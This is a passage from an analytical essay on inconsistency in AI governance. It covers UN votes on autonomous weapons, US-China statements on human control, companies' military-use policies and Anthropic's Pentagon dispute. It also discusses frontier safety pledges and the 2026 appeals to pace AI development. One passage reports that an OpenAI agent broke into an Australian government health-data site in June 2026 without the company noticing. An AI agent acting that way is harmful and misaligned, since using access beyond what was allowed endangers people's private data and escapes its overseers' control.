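Few countries followed the United States. In the General Assembly's First Committee, which votes on these texts before the full Assembly, 161 states supported the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. A year later, 156 did, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that support recovered to 163 in a later vote. Some of these small changes may only reflect which delegations were present. Still, if the example of the strongest military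 power had much influence on what other governments say, the resolution should have lost more than five votes after the United States retreated.

Russia's conduct may have mattered more. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland later left the landmine treaty. Governments that expect an invasion seem reluctant to rule out any weapon, and they base that decision on the threat across the border. By December 2025, only Poland of the six was still abstaining.

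These resolutions mostly call for more talks, so a state gives up almost nothing by voting for one. A better test of states' commitment came in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts particularly harmful arms. In September its members had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) describes the text as a first step towards treaty talks. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then asked the conference to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating one.

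About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference chair still announced that all 128 states had agreed to draft an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The states have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

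Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, reports that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering from the first day. American delegates sought a text everyone could accept but were reluctant to be bound by it, and the United States proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China expressed support for a new protocol, or willingness to accept one, which is easy to reconcile with its narrow definition.

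| Country | Stated position | Assembly votes, 2024 and 2025 | Geneva, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human judgment, at a level that depends on the weapon | Did not oppose; against | Sought a consensus text, resisted binding rules |
| China | Ban on weapons that meet all five conditions | Abstained; abstained | Open to a new protocol |
| Russia | Existing law is enough | Against; against | Led the objections |

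Outsiders know less about which weapons the three countries have used. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia was flying a strike drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets by itself. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. China showed a range of uncrewed weapons at a parade in September 2025 but has not fought a war in which it could use them. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not widespread (Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

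Russia is the most consistent of the three, since it opposes new rules and builds the weapons. It also did the most to weaken the result in Geneva, where a single objector was enough because the convention works by consensus. The seven countries that wanted negotiations could write a treaty outside the convention, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. They would probably get one, but the countries whose weapons worry them most would probably not join.

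### The American and Chinese statements on human control

The United States and China have declared three times, in some form, that humans should stay in control of AI. Each declaration applies equally to both countries, so neither is asking for an exemption, but it is hard to tell what they have agreed to.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This is the most specific of the three, but it covers only the decision itself, not the systems that inform a president. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, including nuclear command and communications, in which AI would help interpret incoming information. A president could personally order a launch because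 software had mistaken something harmless for a missile attack, without violating the statement.

A year later the General Assembly voted on a wider rule requiring human control and oversight over all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour and 9 against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The three Western powers opposed it even though they had made a similar promise in 2022, to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

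Their votes do not show that they plan to automate anything, since they may have objected to the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to the UN telling them how to run their arsenals. Still, a government that wants credit for restraint loses some of it by refusing to make a written commitment that others could hold it to.

The second statement followed Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. According to the Chinese account, which Lonergan quotes, "AI must be kept under human control". The phrase could refer to weapons, chatbots or the danger of losing control of a very powerful system, and each would call for different measures. The two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI and set up an incident-reporting channel. Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification.

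The third statement came out of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television the next day, using the administration's preferred term for AI, "SI" (for "super intelligence"). His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain at least two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover every drone strike. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", under which a general could order a campaign and leave machines to choose each target in it.

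Bessent did not say what counts as a major operation or as involvement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In Geneva, the Americans said only that the two presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny, and they continued to resist a binding treaty there.

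The meaning of "involved" matters because of how fast armies now work. The same account cites media reports that the American military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer reviewing them all would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, while a hundred officers sharing the work would have six minutes for each. The statement permits both arrangements, although they are different kinds of control.

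Even if the rule were precise, outsiders could not check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside but only one was illegal, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. A drone that waits for human approval may differ from one that does not only in a software setting, and that software could be changed the day after an inspection without the inspector knowing.

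The three statements are therefore weak evidence for a country deciding whether to trust either government, because an insincere government could make them while giving up almost nothing. They are more useful to critics, who could quote them if either government later lets a machine make a decision. They would be more useful for this purpose if they specified which decisions they cover.

### How a rival uses the gap

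On 30 September 2026, a Chinese government news site published *中国AI威胁论* ("The 'China AI threat' theory"), a commentary on American double standards by Xie Hui (谢, 2026), who works at a foreign policy institute in Beijing. Xie was responding to Amodei's warnings about Chinese AI and to a Reuters report on Chinese humanoid robots that might one day fight. Xie pointed out that the same report described the US Army exploring military humanoids, and added that Anthropic worked extensively with American security agencies and that Trump had announced on 19 September plans for an "AI force".

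Xie complained that Americans describe military AI as innovation when it is theirs and as a threat when it is Chinese. Xie asked whether they judge danger by how a country uses a technology or by which country has it. This is a fair question, and American officials would find it easier to answer if they could point to limits they had accepted on their own forces.

The commentary is selective, however. Xie cited China's 2021 paper urging great powers to be cautious with military AI, but did not mention China's abstentions at the UN or its definition of the weapons to be banned. Xie also did not cite the formal exemptions in European law, apparently because an army's conduct supports a stronger accusation than a clause in a regulation does.

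In the commentary, Xie accepts that military AI carries real risks and calls for common rules on human control, accountability and miscalculation, but disputes the American case for restricting China's access to technology. As in Chow and Levin's experiments, the charge of inconsistency challenges the right to penalise others. It could undermine that right without weakening support for human control. The commentary does not show whether Beijing would accept such rules if Washington did.

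### Companies' rules on military use

AI companies have set similar limits in their own policies and later changed them. Until January 2024 OpenAI prohibited the use of its models for "military and warfare". It then deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. By the end of the year it was working with Anduril, an American arms company, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

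Google pledged not to build AI for weapons after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. When it dropped the pledge in 2025, Hassabis and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. Both companies retreated openly, which showed their rivals that such promises can be dropped when there is business to be won.

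Anthropic, by contrast, refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and suffered for it. The company was already supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, and its policies let it grant selected government customers exceptions to its usual rules. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out that such weapons might one day be needed.

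Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding them probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. As of those rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.

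OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said it had the same concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted lawful use as the general standard. Its limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so the limit leaves much of that decision to the Pentagon.

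The department said that it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, and that it objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. That is consistent with what Bessent said after Shenzhen, because a government can believe in human control and still want to define it itself. Foreign governments have less reason to accept this distinction, because they saw Washington punish a company in February for insisting on a written limit, then heard in November that Washington supported the principle behind that limit.

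## Governments that urge AI safety while racing

Governments also urge one another to develop civilian AI safely. They seldom break international rules in this area because few bind them. They are inconsistent mostly because they race to develop AI and retreat from their earlier positions on safety. The United States, China, Britain and the European Union have promoted AI safety the most since 2023, and all four also want their own AI industries to grow as fast as possible.

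### The United States: promoter, then opponent

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States joined 27 other countries and the EU in warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The following March, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. An executive order by President Biden required companies to report their largest training runs and share safety test results. His administration was also racing to keep America ahead and restricted China's access to advanced chips, but it could show other countries some restraint at home.

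President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit of February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, but the United States refused. In July the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan kept some safety work, telling officials to test frontier models for national security risks. In December Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

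The American government hardly promoted AI safety abroad for most of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so little of its conduct in that period was hypocritical. Its retreat deprived the norm of a critical state's support. If another government lost interest in AI safety after Paris, it may have been reacting to American opposition or competition rather than to American hypocrisy. Only the periods before January 2025 and after September 2026 can show how audiences respond to a United States that urges safety while racing.

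### The dialogue with China and the incident channel

In September 2026 the United States began promoting a safety norm again, though a much narrower one. Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, as Lonergan recounts. After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

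*中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A 'turning point' for Chinese and American AI?"), a programme by China's state broadcaster CCTV, traces US-China talks on AI to a 2023 agreement between Biden and Xi, which led to a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. The first session after the restart took place that September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who discuss AI risk are therefore close to those who bargain over tariffs and chips, which makes it easier for either side to trade concessions in one area for concessions in the other.

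*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council as promising it "in November 2026". It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

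Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a separate session between officials. Both governments kept their promise if the leaders' conversation counts as the exchange, but if they had promised a working meeting of specialists, there is no sign so far that they held one.

Racing barely contradicts what the two governments now ask of each other. Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. Both can do this while competing, just as Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Lonergan classes the arrangements as confidence-building measures, which make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what either can build. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy,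 2026) similarly treats regular contact as something to establish before an emergency.

Taking part in the talks is therefore weak evidence that either government wants restraint. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials have defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government that cared only about winning would also want that information.

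The incident channel will reveal more once something goes wrong. According to CCTV, Asia Society head Kevin Rudd understood that it was running by early October. But the announcements do not define an incident, and the two governments will often have reasons to keep quiet. The same programme describes an American military chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and forces prepared to board the ship before an officer checked the report. Washington would have a strong motive to explain such a mistake if the ship were Chinese and the boarding had begun, but a motive to say nothing if the officer had caught the error in time.

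Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data site. The company did not notice until August and told Australia on 10 September. An incident channel between two governments would be of little use in an emergency if companies took that long to inform their own governments.

### China: rules for the world, and a plan to lead it

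China proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, followed in 2024 by a plan to help developing countries build AI capacity and in July 2025 by a global action plan. Alongside the action plan, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. In these initiatives, China asks governments to keep AI under human control, respect one another's sovereignty and share the benefits with poorer countries. It also says that the UN should be the main forum, even though the organisation it proposed would be outside the UN.

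China has more binding domestic rules on AI than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. If their services could influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework covers the danger of people losing control of AI, but companies do not have to follow it.

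The 2023 rules also do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory could build a dangerous model for its own research without having to submit it for assessment. Meanwhile, China's five-year plan includes an instruction to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (quoted in Lonergan).

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, an article for the American security site War on the Rocks, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Beijing has so far understood model safety mainly as the safety of the regime. They cite a government think tank's safety benchmark, which tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and historical questions. They also argue that China gains commercially when other countries adopt its standards, because its companies already meet them.

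If they are right, the main gap is between two meanings of the Chinese term *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. Beijing can therefore enforce the norm it has in mind while foreign governments think it has promised something else. But this description does not fit all of China's policy. The framework's warnings about losing control of AI have no obvious connection to protecting the Communist Party's version of history, and Chinese scientists have raised the same danger in international discussions.

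Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun describing China as a "solution contributor". Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that a journalist asked Guo whether China had changed its position, since its new dialogue with Washington looked closer to the American approach. Guo reaffirmed the UN's central role and presented the bilateral talks as compatible with it.

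China officially asks other governments to develop AI and manage its risks together, and does not generally ask them to slow down. This also protects it from the charge of racing, since it can build as fast as it likes without obviously contradicting itself. It would be more exposed if it failed to share what it has promised. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, for example, developing countries could reasonably ask what China had meant by "inclusive" AI.

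Wong and Fedasiuk, two of the sharper critics of China's engagement, suspect that it has been more performance than substance, but think it is gaining ground in developing countries and will bring China diplomatic rewards either way. They therefore believe that insincere promotion can work, though they have a reason to stress China's success because they want the United States to compete in the same forums. The UN record partly supports their view. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote, and more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. But the resolution required almost nothing of its sponsors, and many would have backed help for poorer countries whoever proposed it.

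### Britain and the European Union: retreat at home

Britain convened the Bletchley summit, set up the first government AI safety institute and paid for an international scientific report on AI risks. In 2024 its new government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain too declined to sign the Paris statement, saying it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Days later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from the institute's priorities.

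The retreat was smaller than the new name suggests. The institute's main task from the start was to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it continued to do so. The government's failure to legislate was a greater inconsistency than the name change, because the institute depends on companies agreeing to be tested.

Other governments continued to support similar institutes. Ten founding members, including Kenya and Singapore, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network still existed a year later, with Britain coordinating it, though it had also dropped "safety" from its name. India announced its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and kept the word. The two leading members' example seems to have changed how the network describes its work more than whether governments do it.

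The EU's retreat has more legal effect. It has postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. It kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, so the delay mainly affects protection against unfair or unreliable decisions rather than against the largest risks from frontier AI.

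European officials wanted the delay partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind and companies did not know how to comply. They also feared that Europe was losing ground to America and China, the competitive pressure on strict rules that Simmons and colleagues describe. America's AI race may therefore have weakened European rules without any European concluding that Washington was hypocritical.

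Vietnam and South Korea, which had copied the AI Act, went ahead with their own laws after the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Vietnam's parliament passed its AI law three weeks later. South Korea's law took effect on schedule in January 2026, though the government suspended fines for at least a year, partly because local companies had asked for more time. Both governments had prepared their laws long before, so the European proposal may have come too late to stop them. Brazil is a better test of whether countries retreat when the promoter of a norm does, because its bill had passed only one chamber when the Commission announced its plans. Brazilian legislators who wanted weaker duties could cite the European delay, and the record of their debates would show whether they did.

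### Do export controls make safety look like containment?

People who think the United States talks about safety to hold China back most often cite its export controls on AI chips. Their suspicion is easy to understand, because Bessent treated safety and staying ahead as the same goal in his interview after Shenzhen. He praised the agreement on human control of military AI and also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports.

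Chinese officials and state media complain about the controls. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. After the Washington summit, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), a commentary in the state economic outlet 中国经济网, warned that technological and trade barriers reduce the room for the two countries to cooperate.

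New US export controls on chips have not stopped China from joining AI safety initiatives. The United States tightened its chip rules on 17 October 2023, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Three days later, Xi called for more coordination on AI risk. China has also stayed out of initiatives that the United States did not host. In May 2024 it did not sign the ministerial statement of the Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted.

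These cases count against the claim that controls make cooperation impossible, but they do not show that the controls are harmless, because China gave up very little in any of them. Xi also had other reasons to keep the Shenzhen meeting friendly, such as tariffs, Taiwan and his role as host. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that analysts expect the latest curbs to strain the truce. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), a consultant suggests starting with farm trade, where agreement is easier and could build trust. Any effect of distrust over chips is more likely to appear when one side asks for data centre inspections or a limit on training.

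Even then, a Chinese refusal would be hard to interpret. A country with fewer advanced chips has a material reason to reject a freeze that would lock in its disadvantage, even if it fully believes the American warning. Researchers could separate this motive from distrust of the United States by comparing China's responses to the same proposal from different promoters. If China accepted a testing rule from Singapore that it had refused from the United States, distrust would be the likelier cause. Refusing both would suggest that China was acting in its own interest.

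The controls could also help a safety norm if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits it could check. In the adoption model, this would raise m, the reward for adopting. But Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. If China needs American chips less each year, the offer will be worth less the longer Washington waits.

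### What third countries have done

Most governments have no frontier AI company, and all four promoters address them. These governments' signatures and votes give little sign that any promoter has lost support by racing.

| Text | Circumstances | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | United States and China racing; new American chip controls | 28 countries and the EU signed |
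| American UN resolution, March 2024 | United States racing | Adopted without a vote |
| Chinese UN resolution, July 2024 | China racing | Adopted without a vote |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | United States openly opposed to the safety agenda | About 60 countries signed; United States and Britain refused |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | United States sceptical of global governance | Adopted without a vote |
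| Appointment of the panel's members, February 2026 | United States opposed | 117 in favour, 2 against |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | United States still opposed to global governance | Almost 90 countries and organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China |

Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Singapore signed both the Bletchley and Paris texts. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the 40 experts nominated to the UN's scientific panel, so American opposition did not lead many governments to reject the UN's work on AI. But most of the most advanced developers of the technology the panel studies are in the United States.

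Signing these texts required little of governments, as has voting for most of the UN resolutions on military AI. The texts also changed in content, with the New Delhi summit putting much more weight on access and economic development than Bletchley had. This may be because more developing countries took part, and they had wanted access all along. The leading countries' own lack of caution could also have made it harder to interest others in caution, but the participation of more developing countries is a simpler explanation.

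Their statements support the simpler explanation. President Lula of Brazil told the UN in September 2024 that a few people and companies, in even fewer countries, were gaining control of AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, said there that governing AI also meant ensuring the Global South had access to it. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion African fund and more control over their own data. These complaints about concentration and exclusion do not depend on whether the US and Chinese governments believe their own warnings.

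Complaints about exclusion had a factual basis. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. A government that had no part in writing a rule may resist it even if those who wrote it follow it perfectly. A state or company promoting the rule could win that government over by giving it a seat in the rule-making or access to models, without slowing its own AI development at all.

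Governments that prefer light regulation mostly chose it before the leading promoters retreated. India told its parliament in April 2023 that it was not planning a law to regulate AI's growth. In February 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide, after European officials urged Asian governments to adopt rules like the EU's. Neither choice can be a reaction to the American reversal of 2025 or the European delay that followed, and both fit Acharya's account of localisation.

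In August, the account affiliated with China's state broadcaster demanded that American AI companies first face the same rules. That demand is the closest thing to a penalty for inconsistency, because it attaches a condition to cooperation. But Beijing joined the dialogue the following month without getting this, which suggests the demand was a bargaining position, at least for talks that commit China to little. As with the nuclear powers and the test ban, a specific offer would show whether the condition is real. Washington could propose reciprocal audits of a few American and Chinese companies.

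## AI companies that ask for restraint while they build

Governments have made one another few checkable promises about civilian AI. AI companies have made more specific promises, and researchers have scored some of them, with mediocre results. The leading American companies have since made their most demanding promises depend on what rivals do. In 2026, several of their leaders nevertheless asked the whole industry to slow down while their own companies kept building.

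### How companies score on their pledges

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company against the commitments, based on what it had disclosed publicly. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

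Because the scheme rewards disclosure, it treats a company that kept a promise without disclosing it the same as one that broke it. This matters most for security measures, which companies have good reason not to describe. But other governments and companies also see only the public record, so a company that stays silent can lose credibility even if it did what it promised.

The commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Companies agreed to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed. By the end of 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Zhipu, a Chinese signatory, was among those that had not.

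Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Companies generally failed to say what level of capability would make them pause development, although this was a central part of what they had promised in Seoul.

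The companies never agreed to those 65 criteria, so a score of 35% does not measure compliance. Eight signatories still had no framework ten months after the deadline, which is clearer evidence of breach. The most common flaw in the other signatories' frameworks was vagueness, which makes a later breach hard to prove.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Three leading developers have also loosened their own limits in case competitors do not accept similar ones. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described its strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. That April OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and committed to disclosing publicly if it did so.

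Anthropic followed in February 2026, dropping an unconditional promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. The company said it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

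All three companies made their changes openly, so they deceived nobody. Anthropic retreated furthest because its original promise had been the firmest. Under the three policies, if one company relaxes its safeguards, the others can treat that as a reason to relax theirs, and each can truthfully say it followed its own rules.

### The appeals of 2026

In July 2026, the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of AI development done by AI itself. They did not ask any company to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some signatories had considerable influence over the pace of AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that laboratories should start designing such tools voluntarily, before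 the government got involved.

Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September that proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether companies kept their safety commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though parts of this would be legally difficult without government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately and on its own, but that is the only one of the three that would not by itself slow development.

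*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the essay Amodei also asked the American government to keep China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

Rival leaders agreed within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic but also rents data centre capacity to it, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

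Altman's reply was a shift in emphasis for OpenAI. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the company as saying that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Anthropic had not slowed down in the meantime, yet OpenAI, its closest rival, still endorsed the norm. But OpenAI had other reasons to endorse it, because its own agents had caused the summer's most alarming incident and the public and Congress were angry.

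President Trump refused, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and saying he wanted to keep America's lead, The Straits Times reported. This objection had nothing to do with Anthropic's inconsistency. If the company had stopped training models before publishing the essay, Trump would have had more reason to worry about losing to China. The White House later accepted part of the plan. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Anthropic had already adopted embedded evaluators, which were the least demanding part of its proposal.

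Karpf accepts that Amodei believes the warnings, but thinks he puts commercial ambition first, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public on 19 November, in a share sale that raised $81 billion. Karpf also argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company, and that the industry should not shape its own regulation.

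The February rewrite of the scaling policy supports the prediction about revision. The claim that all the proposals favour Anthropic looks weaker after Amodei's 30 November sequel. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that states should be free in most areas to go beyond a federal law, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm. Both proposals would expose Anthropic along with everyone else. Karpf's point about self-regulation is mostly about standing. A legislature that distrusts Amodei can take the idea of mandatory testing and write the rules without Anthropic's help.

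### What Anthropic did in November

In the sequel, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a requirement to pace the frontier. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the pacing requirement would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

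Amodei also listed steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law.

- It had begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised in September.
- It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.
- It had moved the start of pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, from November to January for its next Claude model, a delay of at least six weeks.
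- It had paused the general release of new advanced models while safety and security measures caught up, as reported by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) notes that Anthropic wants other companies to delay training too. Amodei said publicly that no particular incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

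Anthropic still asks for more restraint than it practices. The law Amodei proposes would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a model could help build its successor. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, pointed out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of that. Anthropic is partly complying with a rule that does not exist yet. It can argue that a longer wait is feasible only if rivals wait too, but that does not explain why it should wait 14 days rather than 30.

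Critics who want more caution were not satisfied. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once considered its closest ally. Mowshowitz, a member of that community, supports much of the proposed law but objects to the strategy behind it. In the sequel, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and leads others to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages its competitors to join both races.

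### What Beijing objected to

Chinese critics had at least three possible objections to the September essay: American companies were still building AI, Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to chips, and he ran an American competitor while asking for restraint. Their replies combine these objections but give some more weight than others.

| Speaker | Main complaint |
|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition |
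| Commerce ministry | American pursuit of "technological hegemony" |
| Global Times editorial | Technological barriers, and excluding China from AI governance |
| Xiang Ligang, technology commentator | Asking for cooperation while restricting chips and widening the American lead |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models |
| Ma Jihua, telecoms analyst | Companies want others to slow down "while they keep running" |

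Ma was the only one whose main point was that AI companies keep building. "No company will actually slow down," he told Global Times, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Neither ministry is reported to have mentioned this point.

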